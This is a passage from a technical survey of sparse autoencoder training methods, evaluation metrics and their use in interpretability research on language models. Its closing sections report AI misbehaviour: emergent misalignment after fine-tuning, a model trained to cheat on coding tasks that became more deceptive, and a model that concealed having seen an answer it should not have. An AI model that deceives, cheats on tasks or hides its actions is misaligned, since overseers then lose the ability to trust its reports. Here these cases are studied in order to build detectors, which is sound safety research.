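Hedging occurs in the small inner dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds some of the child latent's direction to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. They therefore proposed a "balance Matryoshka" SAE, which multiplies each reconstruction error by a weight β_m so that the two effects can cancel.

They first simulated a parent feature with three children and an inner dictionary of one latent. The SAE showed absorption with an inner weight of zero and hedging with a very high one, but was nearly correct at 0.25. On Gemma 2 2B, they used five dictionary sizes from 128 to 32,768 and gave each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest had a weight of 0.32. Over ten seeds per setting, this did better than ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on TPP, sparse probing and feature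 splitting, and absorption stayed low. The exception was SCR, which improved as the inner weights increased. They could not fully explain this, since SCR and TPP should measure the same thing.

Cancelling two errors does not remove their causes. One weight per dictionary cannot always balance every parent with all its children, so Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

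### C²R

Cross-sample consistency regularization (C²R) is motivated by the fact that ordinary sparsity penalties are computed separately for each token. Suppose a concept occurs on 100 tokens with strength 1. One latent could fire on all of them, or two latents could each fire on a different 50. Both codes use one latent per token and have a total L1 of 100, so neither L0 nor L1 favours the single latent.

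Jin and colleagues instead take the Euclidean norm of each latent's strengths across the batch (the square root of the sum of their squares) and add up the norms. For the single latent this is √100 = 10, and for the two latents it is 2√50 ≈ 14.1, so splitting the concept now costs more. Applied to every pair of latents, such a penalty would merge unrelated concepts, so C²R applies it only to latents with similar directions:

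L_C²R = (1/m) Σᵢ ρᵢ² (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

Here j is the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to latent i's, ρᵢ is their cosine similarity (set to zero if negative), and zᵢ lists latent i's activations across the batch. C²R finds these neighbours within chunks of 8,192 latents every fifth step, as the faster version of OrtSAE does.

#### When the penalty discourages absorption

Jin and colleagues analyse a parent and a child with a degree of absorption α between 0 and 1. Let A be the sum of the parent's squared strengths on tokens where it occurs alone, C the same sum where both occur, and B the sum of the squared strengths of the child's own part. The two norms then add up to

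√(A + (1 − α)²C) + √(B + α²C).

Setting the derivative to zero shows that this sum increases with α only when

α ≥ 1 / (1 + √(A/B)).

The threshold is low if the parent often occurs alone. In SAEs on Gemma, the median value of A/B was 81.6, which gives a threshold of about 0.10. The condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs examined, and the others had little absorption.

Below the threshold, however, more absorption makes the norms smaller, so they cannot remove absorption completely. The factor ρ² makes up for this, because it falls to zero when the two directions are perpendicular. In the earlier example, a parent is present in 25% of inputs and its child in 5%, always with the parent. If all strengths are 1, then A = 0.20 and B = C = 0.05 per input:

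| Degree of absorption | Sum of norms, divided by the square root of the batch size | ρ² | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.724 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.707 | 0.10 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 0.763 | 0.50 | 0.382 |

The sum of norms is lowest when a third of the parent has been absorbed, but the product is lowest with no absorption. Near zero, C²R therefore works by pushing directions apart, as OrtSAE does, but it pushes harder on latents that fire often and strongly, which may be why fewer of its latents die.

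#### Comparison with OrtSAE and Matryoshka

Jin and colleagues trained all the SAEs in the next table on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The first three columns of results are averages over five seeds. The KL score is the rescaled KL divergence described earlier, where 1 is perfect.

| SAE | Absorption rate | Nearest-neighbour cosine | KL score | SCR | TPP | Latents that never fire |
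|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.9621 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.06% |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.9597 | 0.117 | 0.037 | 0.10% |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.9615 | 0.086 | 0.006 | 4.61% |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.9628 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.90% |

The paper presents the nearest-neighbour cosine as its measure of composition, but C²R and OrtSAE are both trained to reduce it. C²R probably does have less absorption than OrtSAE. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.047–0.084 for C²R and 0.062–0.102 for OrtSAE), but C²R had less absorption in all five further comparisons, which varied the model, the layer or the training text. Some of this advantage may come from tuning, because Jin and colleagues chose the strongest C²R penalty that did not harm reconstruction but report no similar search for OrtSAE.

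Matryoshka had the least absorption in every comparison except one on Qwen3-8B, where even BatchTopK had almost none (0.007). It also had the best SCR and TPP scores. These results favour Matryoshka for removing or isolating concepts, but C²R is the better choice if reconstruction matters more.

These scores need to be checked against reconstruction because they can improve while it gets worse. In the paper's variant without the factor ρ², absorption fell to 0.052 and the automated interpretability score rose from 0.924 to 0.987, but the KL score dropped to 0.844, meaning that the latents together described the model much less accurately.

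### Tree SAE

Matryoshka SAEs encourage a hierarchy but don't record which latent is the parent of which. In Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE, a latent below the top level can be assigned a parent, and it can then fire only when that parent fires. If "starts with E" is the parent of "elephant", then "elephant" cannot fire without it, which rules out full absorption for that pair.

The loss sums reconstruction errors across levels, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. The tree also changes during training. When a latent has not activated for 10 million tokens, the method can move it to a parent with a large total error relative to its number of children.

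The tree is limited because each latent has at most one parent. A latent for "elephant" could belong under both a general latent for animals and one for words that start with E, but the tree can protect only one of these general latents.

Cao and colleagues tested the method mainly on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80. Compared with Matryoshka SAEs, absorption and splitting were similar and the nearest-neighbour cosine was slightly higher. Reconstruction was better than with either Matryoshka or TopK SAEs. These results are encouraging, but the main comparison covers only one layer of a small model.

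The researchers also tested whether assigned parents and children belong together. For each pair, they trained a probe to detect the child's concept and checked whether the parent and child latents were both among the five latents with directions closest to the probe's. Tree SAE's pairs passed far more often than the others'. But Cao and colleagues argue mathematically that Tree SAE's training loss encourages pairs to pass this test, so the result is weak evidence of how useful the pairs are.

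The main drawback is more dead latents, since a latent with an unsuitable parent may never fire. In one experiment, moving latents reduced the share of dead latents at the third level from 8% to almost zero. Halfway through training, the method also detaches any remaining dead latents from their parents. Cao and colleagues still report more dead latents than in other SAEs and suggest a less rigid gate.

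### When orthogonality is the wrong goal

Related concepts may share a direction in the model itself. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson et al., 2025) builds on earlier evidence that a model represents "corgi" as the sum of "dog" and a part that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. If so, the directions for "corgi" and "greyhound" are similar because both contain "dog".

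The latents can be perpendicular despite this overlap if a "dog" latent fires too. The "corgi" latent then needs to add only what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Tree SAE's latents follow this pattern, with a cosine between parent and child latents that averages only 0.044 in magnitude.

Orthogonality causes problems when the model uses two similar directions as separate units and the SAE has no general latent for what they share. Suppose two atoms have a cosine of 0.5, so they are 60° apart. Making their latents perpendicular turns each one 15° away from its atom. When one atom occurs alone, its latent misses 6.7% of the atom's squared length. The other latent can supply the missing part by firing at 0.26 times the atom's length, but then it fires on an input that doesn't contain its concept.

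Concepts arranged in a circle are even harder to represent with orthogonal latents. The directions for twelve months evenly spaced around a circle each have a cosine of 0.87 with their neighbours, but a plane can contain only two mutually perpendicular directions.

OrtSAE can keep similar directions if the benefit to reconstruction outweighs the penalty. But its average nearest-neighbour cosine on Gemma was barely above chance, so few close pairs can remain. A useful test would be to check whether latents for known groups of related concepts also fire on each other's concepts, for example whether the "Monday" latent fires faintly on "Tuesday".

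Muchane and colleagues use a gentler penalty, which makes one latent's encoder row perpendicular to another latent's decoder direction. The two decoder directions can stay 60° apart without either encoder responding to the other latent's concept. They apply the penalty only to general latents, each of which has its own small SAE for specific cases. They are unsure whether it makes the latents combine more cleanly, but it left far fewer latents dead.

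### Similar pairs and sparse combinations

OrtSAE and C²R look for pairs of similar directions, while the decomposability penalty looks for directions that a few parts can reconstruct. The difference matters most for latents with many parts. If a, b, c and e are perpendicular directions of length one, then

d = (a + b + c + e) / 2

also has length one. Its cosine with each part is only 0.5, although the four parts reconstruct it exactly. With n equal parts, the cosine is 1/√n, so OrtSAE's penalty on the latent falls as 1/n. Levinson's meta-SAE, with eight meta-latents active on average, can reconstruct the direction exactly for up to eight parts if it has learned them:

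| Equal parts | Cosine with each part | OrtSAE's squared cosine | Squared error with eight meta-latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

Composite latents are even harder to detect by comparing pairs if their parts have no latents of their own. Two four-part latents that share one part have a cosine of 0.25, which adds only 0.06 for each latent to the sum in OrtSAE's penalty. OrtSAE also pushes a latent away from only one neighbour at a time, which may move it closer to its other parts.

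Pairwise penalties are better at finding near-duplicates. Two latents with a cosine of 0.97 each add 0.94 to OrtSAE's sum, but a small meta-SAE may not assign a meta-latent to a direction that only two latents share. The decomposability penalty also wouldn't move d if the meta-SAE reconstructed it perfectly. The two approaches could complement each other, but Levinson compared the decomposability penalty only with ordinary SAEs. Training SAEs with each penalty on the same model would show whether searching for combinations justifies training the extra SAE.

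The table below compares the four methods. Unless it names another model or SAE, its figures are for Gemma 2 2B relative to BatchTopK.

| Method | What it targets | Main gains | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrtSAE | Pairs of latents with similar decoder directions | 53–65% less absorption (the lowest figure is from Llama 3 8B); somewhat better SCR | Explained variance about 0.01 lower; 4–11% more training time; 4.6% dead latents in one replication; may separate concepts that truly share a direction |
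| Matryoshka | General latents that stop firing or disappear | About 80–90% less absorption; best SCR and TPP scores | Explained variance 0.02–0.03 lower; 15–50% more training time; hedging in the inner dictionaries |
| C²R | One concept spread over several similar latents | About 65% less absorption; better SCR and TPP than OrtSAE | Almost no loss in reconstruction at the recommended strength; 0.9% dead latents; shares OrtSAE's pressure towards orthogonality |
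| Tree SAE | Children that fire without their parents | Absorption similar to Matryoshka and better reconstruction on GPT-2 small; an explicit tree of latents | More dead latents; only one parent per latent; little testing on larger models |

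## Judging what the loss in reconstruction means

Most methods that make latents more atomic also make the reconstruction less accurate. This loss of accuracy can look large or small depending on the unit, and one published figure makes it look negligible by using the wrong unit. Part of the loss may also be harmless, because an SAE with too few active latents can reconstruct better with wrong directions than with right ones.

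### One cost in several units

In Levinson's test, GPT-2 large on its own has a cross-entropy of 3.47 nats per token. The ordinary SAE's reconstructions raise this by 0.087 nats, and those of the SAE with the decomposability penalty raise it by about 0.108. There are several ways to express the difference:

| Unit | Ordinary SAE | With penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE increase in nats | 0.087 | 0.108 | 0.021 |
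| CE increase as a share of the model's CE | 2.5% | 3.1% | 0.6 points |
| Increase in perplexity | 9.1% | 11.4% | 2.3 points |
| Damage relative to the ordinary SAE | 100% | 124% | 24% |

Most of the 3.47 nats of cross-entropy would remain even if the SAE reconstructed perfectly, so the increase looks small as a share of that total. The last row is more informative for comparing two training methods, but it still needs the figure in nats beside it, because a 24% increase in a negligible loss would not matter.

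On Gemma 2 9B, the ordinary SAE raised cross-entropy by 0.1602 nats, and the penalty added another 0.0196, making the increase 12% larger. That extra 0.0196 nats is less than 0.3% of the model's cross-entropy, partly because that cross-entropy was implausibly high.

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example. An SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4's activations, had a loss recovered of 98.2% with zeroed activations as the baseline. But when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. Zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that even an increase equivalent to losing 90% of the training compute looks small by comparison.

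### The 0.0075% figure

Levinson also calls the increase in squared error negligible in absolute terms. The error rose by 0.010, from 0.097, and activation vectors at that layer have an average length of 133.3. Dividing 0.010 by 133.3 gives 0.0075%.

This calculation divides a squared error by a length, so the units don't match. If every activation were ten times as large, the squared error would be a hundred times as large but the length only ten times. The percentage would grow tenfold even though the SAE was no better or worse, so the percentage has no clear meaning at any scale of activations.

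It probably also compares normalised activations with raw ones. Gao and colleagues, for example, scale every activation vector to length one before they train the SAE or measure its error. Levinson does not mention normalisation, but an error of 0.097 seems too small for raw activations. The mean and standard deviation of their lengths give an average squared length of about 68,000. If 0.097 were the squared length of the error on raw vectors, the SAE would miss about 0.0001% of that. If it were an average over the 1,280 coordinates, the SAE would miss 0.2%.

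Both would be surprisingly good. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) cites a public SAE for GPT-2 small that misses 7% of the variance with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, close to Levinson's settings. If the vectors have length one, an error of 0.097 would mean that Levinson's SAE misses 9.7% of the squared length, which is much more typical. The penalty would then add another 1% of the squared length to the error, or 133 times the published figure. Levinson's public code should show which scale applies.

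The relative increase of 9.3% avoids the problem because, as with explained variance, the scale cancels out.

### A fair comparison

A fair test of a penalty would go like this:

1. Train both kinds of SAE on the same layer and text, with the same width, L0 and number of tokens. Measure L0 again after training, because the fixed threshold that replaces BatchTopK's ranking can change it.
2. Train at least three SAEs of each kind, and preferably five, with different seeds.
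3. Repeat this for several strengths of the penalty. Also train ordinary SAEs with several values of L0 and several widths.
4. Plot the measure of atomicity against the CE increase, with one point per SAE.
5. Compare SAEs with the same CE increase. The penalty is worth using if its SAEs are more atomic than any ordinary SAE that does equal damage.
6. Retrain the chosen setting with new seeds and report those results.

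The test can detect smaller differences with more seeds. If scores have a standard deviation of s across runs, then with three runs of each kind, the difference between the two averages must exceed about 2.3s to be significant at the 5% level. With five runs of each kind, it must exceed about 1.5s.

Equal training is harder to define when SAEs differ in width. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE on GPT-2 small needs to converge grows roughly as the 0.6 power of its width. An SAE twice as wide therefore needs about 1.5 times as many tokens, so training two SAEs of different widths on the same number of tokens favours the narrower one.

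The ordinary SAEs in step 3 matter because changing L0 or width may give the same result with a smaller increase in error. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the error of SAEs on GPT-4 from their L0 and width. At Levinson's width of 20,480, halving L0 from 64 to 32 would raise the error by 9.3%, the same increase that Levinson's penalty causes. Halving the width would raise it by 8%. The numbers for GPT-2 large will differ, but these suggest that the penalty raises the error as much as a substantial change in L0 or width does. Narrower SAEs also tend to have less absorption and composition, so it is worth checking whether one of them would work as well as an SAE trained with the penalty.

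Levinson's results show what can go wrong without these steps. Of the nine penalty settings, only the selected one has a lower mean |φ| than the average of the four other ordinary SAEs (2.15 × 10⁻³). The three with λ₂ = 0.1, the value Levinson suggests where reconstruction matters most, scored between 2.18 and 2.23 × 10⁻³. By this measure they were no better than the ordinary SAEs, and they had 2–4% more squared error than the baseline.

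The four SAEs also varied by only about 0.01 × 10⁻³, so a different seed probably doesn't explain the baseline's higher score. If the baseline's training or measurement differed in some other way, the comparison already fails at step 1, and the true effect of the selected setting depends on which ordinary SAEs match it.

#### Which measures to plot

Some measures are too noisy for this kind of comparison. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times on each of six benchmarks from SAEBench, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. From the spread, Chanin calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable:

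| Benchmark | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 data sets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

OrtSAE's improvement in SCR on Gemma, from 0.308 to 0.322, is smaller than either threshold for SCR. SCR and TPP also have more serious problems than noise. With 500 latents zeroed, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. On simulated data, SCR ranked an SAE with perfect latents below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using either score. These problems weaken the earlier case for Matryoshka SAEs and C²R where it rests on SCR and TPP, but not the evidence on absorption, which Chanin did not audit.

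Sparse probing with 113 data sets was the most reliable of the six benchmarks, although even it did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. When Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, several other benchmarks ranked a different variant first for each seed.

### When the worse dictionary reconstructs better

Lower reconstruction error is not always better, though this report has treated it that way so far. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that this assumption fails when L0 is too low.

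Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions and strength 1. Each occurs alone in 20% of inputs, and they occur together in another 10%. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. In the correct dictionary, the latents point along A and B. In the mixed dictionary, A's latent is rotated 22.5° towards B.

| Input | Squared error, correct dictionary | Squared error, mixed dictionary |
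|---|---|---|
| A alone (20%) | 0 | 0.15 |
| B alone (20%) | 0 | 0 |
| Both (10%) | 1 | 0.29 |
| Average over all inputs | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The mixed dictionary has about 40% less error because its first latent includes some of B, which lowers the error when B is present too. The calculation is the same as for hedging, but the cause is different. This SAE has a latent for B, but its L0 is too low for that latent to fire as well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove for two features that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low, so training moves away from it.

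They then simulated 50 perpendicular features with random correlations between them, about 11 of which were active at a time. They trained SAEs with 50 latents and built another by hand from the true features. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 and the hand-built one 4.88. A researcher who chose between them by reconstruction would therefore pick the trained SAE, even though every one of its latents mixed several features. Each latent contained positive amounts of features that tend to occur together and negative amounts of those that tend to occur apart.

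With an L0 of 11, the trained SAE learned all 50 features correctly. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to 11 learned the correct features, while those that started at 2 did not fully recover.

Reconstruction isn't a reliable guide even when L0 is suitable. In the simulation by Korznikov and colleagues described earlier, most types of SAE missed nearly all the features even though their width and L0 matched the data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used more realistic simulated data, with hierarchies and correlations among its 16,384 features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, despite reconstructing poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed best but recovered the features poorly.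 Making the features more correlated increased the variance explained but made the latents slightly less accurate.

### Finding a suitable L0

Nobody knows how many features are active in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure. If latents mix the same correlated features, their decoder directions should become more similar. They therefore average the size of the cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

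c_dec = average of |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)| over all i < j

In the simulation with 50 features, c_dec was lowest at the true L0. To apply the method to a language model, one trains SAEs of the same width with a range of L0s and plots c_dec. A suitable L0 lies near the elbow of the curve, just above the L0s where c_dec starts to rise steeply.

For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the elbow was at an L0 of about 200. Sparse probing on more than 100 tasks also worked best at that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use have too few active latents.

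The agreement between the two measures is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a match with known features. A sparse probe can set its own threshold for each latent, so it does not penalise latents that fire too often, as Chanin points out. The best L0 for probing may therefore be higher than the L0 at which latents fire most accurately.

The c_dec curve can also be nearly flat over a wide range. On layer 5 of Gemma, its lowest point was at an L0 well above the elbow, so the measure is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. There may be no single best L0, since at an L0 of 750 some latents on Gemma seemed to have become cleaner while others had become more mixed.

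A suitable L0 depends on width, since a narrower SAE represents fewer features. In the simulation with 50 features, the suitable L0 fell from 11 to 7.6 when the SAE had only 25 latents. OrtSAE and similar methods directly reduce the similarity of decoder directions, so c_dec should be measured on ordinary SAEs. The same sweep gives a rough estimate of K, the number of active atoms, which Peng and colleagues treat as known in their theory.

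### Removing an artefact or losing information

The main experiments on Gemma 2 2B used an L0 of 40 for Matryoshka SAEs, 70 for OrtSAE and 100 for C²R, all at layer 12. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's sweep at that layer, the elbow was near 200. Levinson used an L0 of 64 on GPT-2 large, for which there is no such estimate. If the ordinary SAEs in these comparisons lower their error by mixing correlated features, part of the extra error from a method that separates the features would come from that separation, which improves the latents.

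A correct dictionary can have more reconstruction error than one that mixes features, and the gap could easily be as large as the increase in error from a penalty. In the 50-feature simulation, the correct dictionary had 79% more error than the mixed one at an L0 of 5, while Levinson's penalty raised the error by 9.3%. But a penalty can also turn latents away from the right directions. Levinson's strongest setting raised the error by 13–20% and made mean |φ| worse, which looks more like damage than the removal of an artefact.

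Several experiments could show whether the penalised SAE's extra reconstruction error comes from removing mixing or from losing information. The simplest is to repeat the comparison at a higher L0. Mixing improves reconstruction only while the SAE has too few active latents, so extra error caused by removing it should shrink as L0 approaches a suitable value. If the gap stays the same, the penalised SAE is probably losing information.

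Another way to tell is to break the error down by context. In the example with A and B, the correct dictionary has more error when the features occur together and less when A occurs alone. An SAE that has stopped guessing should show the same pattern for features that usually coincide, with more error in typical contexts and less in unusual ones. If it has lost information, the error should rise in both. The average CE increase can't distinguish the two cases, because losing a guess that is usually right may also worsen the language model's predictions.

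Training probes on the two SAEs' reconstructions would also help. If a probe can detect a concept in the ordinary SAE's reconstruction but not in the penalised one's, even in contexts without the concepts that usually occur with it, the penalised SAE has lost that concept.

The most direct test would be to add each penalty when training an SAE on data with known features, and see whether the latents match the true features better as the reconstruction error rises. Training an SAE on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's simulated data takes only 15–20 minutes on one H100 GPU.

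### Description length

The comparisons above treat atomicity and reconstruction as separate axes. Ayonrinde and colleagues put them on one scale by treating an SAE as a way to compress activations. A sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly, and a receiver with the same decoder rebuilds the vector. Among SAEs that reconstruct equally well, the best is the one that needs the fewest bits. With D latents and B bits for each activation strength, the description length per token is at most about

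DL = L0 · (B + log₂ D).

The term log₂ D is the number of bits needed to identify one of the D latents. For the GPT-2 small SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, at 7 bits per strength, the total is 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

At the other extreme, an SAE could have a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Its L0 would be 1, but identifying the active latent would take 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 bits for this case because they multiply 1,999 by 7. Their formula adds the two numbers, so the total should be 2,006. That is still more than 1,405, so this useless SAE scores worse on description length, although it would score better on L0 alone.

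To choose an SAE, Ayonrinde and colleagues set a maximum error, train SAEs of various widths and L0s that just meet it, and round the activation strengths as coarsely as the limit allows. They calculate each SAE's description length from how often each latent takes each value. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had latents for nearly whole digits, and denser ones for small fragments.

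Description length can also discourage composition. Suppose that A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. An SAE can have a latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". Counting only the bits that say whether each latent fires, the two codes compare as follows:

| Inputs with both | L0, atomic | L0, composed | Bits, atomic | Bits, composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
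| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

The composed code has a lower L0 in both rows, but its description length is shorter only when A and B occur together in more than about 2.5% of inputs in this example. Comparing description lengths therefore gives a definite rule for when to give a combination its own latent.

However, the rule doesn't protect against absorption. In the earlier example, a parent is present in 25% of inputs and its child in 5%. Describing their latents takes 1.10 bits per input if both fire whenever they should, but 1.01 bits if the parent's latent stays silent when the child is present. The atomic code is shorter only if the sender skips the child's latent whenever the parent is absent, which reduces the length to 0.99 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest SAEs with this kind of tree structure, but ordinary SAEs don't have it.

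The method is also limited because it can only compare SAEs with equal error. Levinson's two SAEs have the same width and L0, so the formula gives both 1,365 bits at 7 bits per strength, although the penalised one reconstructs worse. To compare them, one would have to raise the penalised SAE's L0 until the errors matched, which would add about 21 bits for each additional active latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that description length can't select an L0 at a fixed width, because changing L0 changes the error.

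Setting the maximum error too high can favor mixed latents again. In the 50-feature simulation, the mixed dictionary reaches an error of 2.73 with five active latents, while the correct one needs more to reach the same error. If the maximum were set at 2.73, the mixed dictionary would probably have the shorter description. Description length is therefore a safer guide when the maximum error is small, which in a language model usually requires training wider SAEs with a higher L0.

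## What atomic latents are worth for detecting misalignment and steering

A loss in reconstruction is worth accepting only if the latents become more useful. Levinson wants atomic latents for detecting misalignment and steering models, but tests neither use. The practical case for the penalty therefore depends on arguments and on studies of other dictionaries.

### False alarms and misses

The simplest detector raises an alarm whenever one chosen latent fires. Suppose a model fabricates information in one message out of 10,000, and a developer wants to find those messages. In a million messages, there are 100 to find. An atomic latent for fabricated information might fire on 90 of them and on one in 1,000 of the other messages.

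A blended latent might also fire on "fabrication" in the sense of manufacturing, which could come up in 1% of messages. An absorbed latent would miss cases instead. If a narrower latent for made-up citations has absorbed half of the fabrications, the general latent doesn't fire on them.

| Latent | Fabrications found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 90 of 100 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
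| Blended | 90 of 100 | about 11,000 | 0.8% |
| Absorbed | 45 of 100 | about 1,000 | 4.3% |

With the blended latent, someone would have to read about 123 flagged messages to find one fabrication, compared with 12 for the atomic latent. So many flags are false because fabrications are rare. If 1% of messages contained one, 45% of the blended latent's flags would be correct, compared with 90% of the atomic latent's.

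A classifier that uses many latents can avoid both problems by giving a negative weight to a latent for manufacturing and a positive weight to the one for made-up citations. But it needs labelled examples to learn these weights, so atomicity matters most when someone has none and must choose latents by their explanations. Without a sensitivity test, that person is also unlikely to notice absorption.

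### Finding misaligned models

Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its causes in OpenAI's GPT-4o, using an SAE with 2.1 million latents:

1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen.
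2. They took the top 1,000 and added each one's decoder direction to the original model's activations.
3. They kept the ten that most increased misaligned answers. Subtracting these directions from misaligned models reduced such answers.

The strongest of the ten, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, fires on speech by morally questionable characters. Its activation rose more in every misaligned model they examined than in any aligned one. Many of the others concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

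The toxic persona latent was also clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the resulting models still scored 0% on the misalignment evaluation. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. This early rise could be a useful warning, but a developer checking whether a particular model is misaligned might count it as a false alarm. The latent's rise in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks is more encouraging. That model also scored 0% on the main evaluation, but other tests found that it had become more deceptive.

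Wang and colleagues point out that this was an easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that revealed it, and compared models before and after a brief fine-tuning. They had also ranked the latents using some of the same misaligned models that they later used the toxic persona latent to identify. Their most encouraging result for unknown problems came from ranking latents using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise them among the others.

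Finding the latents relevant to misalignment could be difficult. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), most of the latents that changed most had no apparent connection to alignment, and many related to the structure of prompts and conversations. But latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in every model, while those for refusal and empathetic language fell. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* likewise found that some of the latents that fell most represent helpful assistants and contribute to aligned behaviour.

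#### Did these latents need to be atomic?

The persona latents are probably not atomic. Wang and colleagues found that the decoder directions of the toxic and sarcastic persona latents were much more similar to each other than those of random latents, which suggests that the two latents share parts. Their summary of the toxic persona latent also covers two topics, toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships.

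Blending may have done little harm here because the method compares averages. Suppose a latent fires on an unrelated topic in 1% of tokens both before and after fine-tuning, while firings on toxic speech rise from 0 to 0.1%. The latent's average firing rate rises by 0.1 percentage points, just as it would without the unrelated meaning. The method would raise a false alarm only if fine-tuning changed how often the other topic came up. For example, training a model to write comedy could make a sarcasm latent fire more often without making the model misaligned. A detector that checks one message at a time has no baseline to subtract.

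Wang and colleagues used a single SAE, so their results can't show whether a more atomic one would have worked better. The closest evidence is that Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs at sparse probing, but that comparison tested only ordinary concepts. A more direct test would be to train both kinds of SAE on the same model, have people choose latents by their explanations alone, and compare false alarms at the same detection rate on misaligned models that weren't used to choose the latents.

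#### Latents that cause the behaviour

A large rise in activation does not show that a latent causes misbehaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore estimated each latent's effect on the answer. For a latent with decoder direction d, the estimate at one token is

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d).

Here a is the activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on a given answer. The estimate is high if moving along d would make the answer more likely and the activation already lies further along d than usual. They calculated the estimate for misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts and ranked latents by the difference between the two. The top 100 in this ranking included more latents that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the top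 100 ranked by change in activation.

The formula uses only the decoder direction and ignores whether the latent fires, which should help with absorption. On the word "elephant", the activation still has its full "starts with E" component even if the "starts with E" latent doesn't fire, so the estimate can still pick out that latent. But any other active feature with a similar direction also contributes to the estimate.

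Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the method to two problems, emergent misalignment and a tendency to validate users' beliefs inappropriately. The same latent ranked first in both cases, and adding its direction increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%. They call it "provocative" because it makes the model write in an aggressive and extreme style. If the latent represents a single concept that the model uses in both behaviours, a more atomic dictionary would not separate the two, and an alarm from this latent would still not show which problem the model has.

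#### Audits of new models

Developers also use latents to study models before release. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic lists SAE latents among the methods it tried in the alignment assessment. Its report on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) gives examples, including one in which an earlier version of the model accidentally saw an answer it was not supposed to see and then concealed this. Anthropic found no worrying latents active when the model saw the answer, but latents for cheating, avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active afterwards.

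The timing fits the events well, but Anthropic was examining a transcript it already considered suspicious. Such cases don't show how often the same latents fire during harmless work. Anthropic also studied post-training, the extended training that turns a language model into an assistant, and found no clear correlation between how much a latent's activation changed and how strongly the latent affected behaviour. The effects of individual latents also often changed during this training. Ranking latents by their rise in activation may therefore work less well than it did for GPT-4o's brief fine-tuning.

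### Comparison with linear probes

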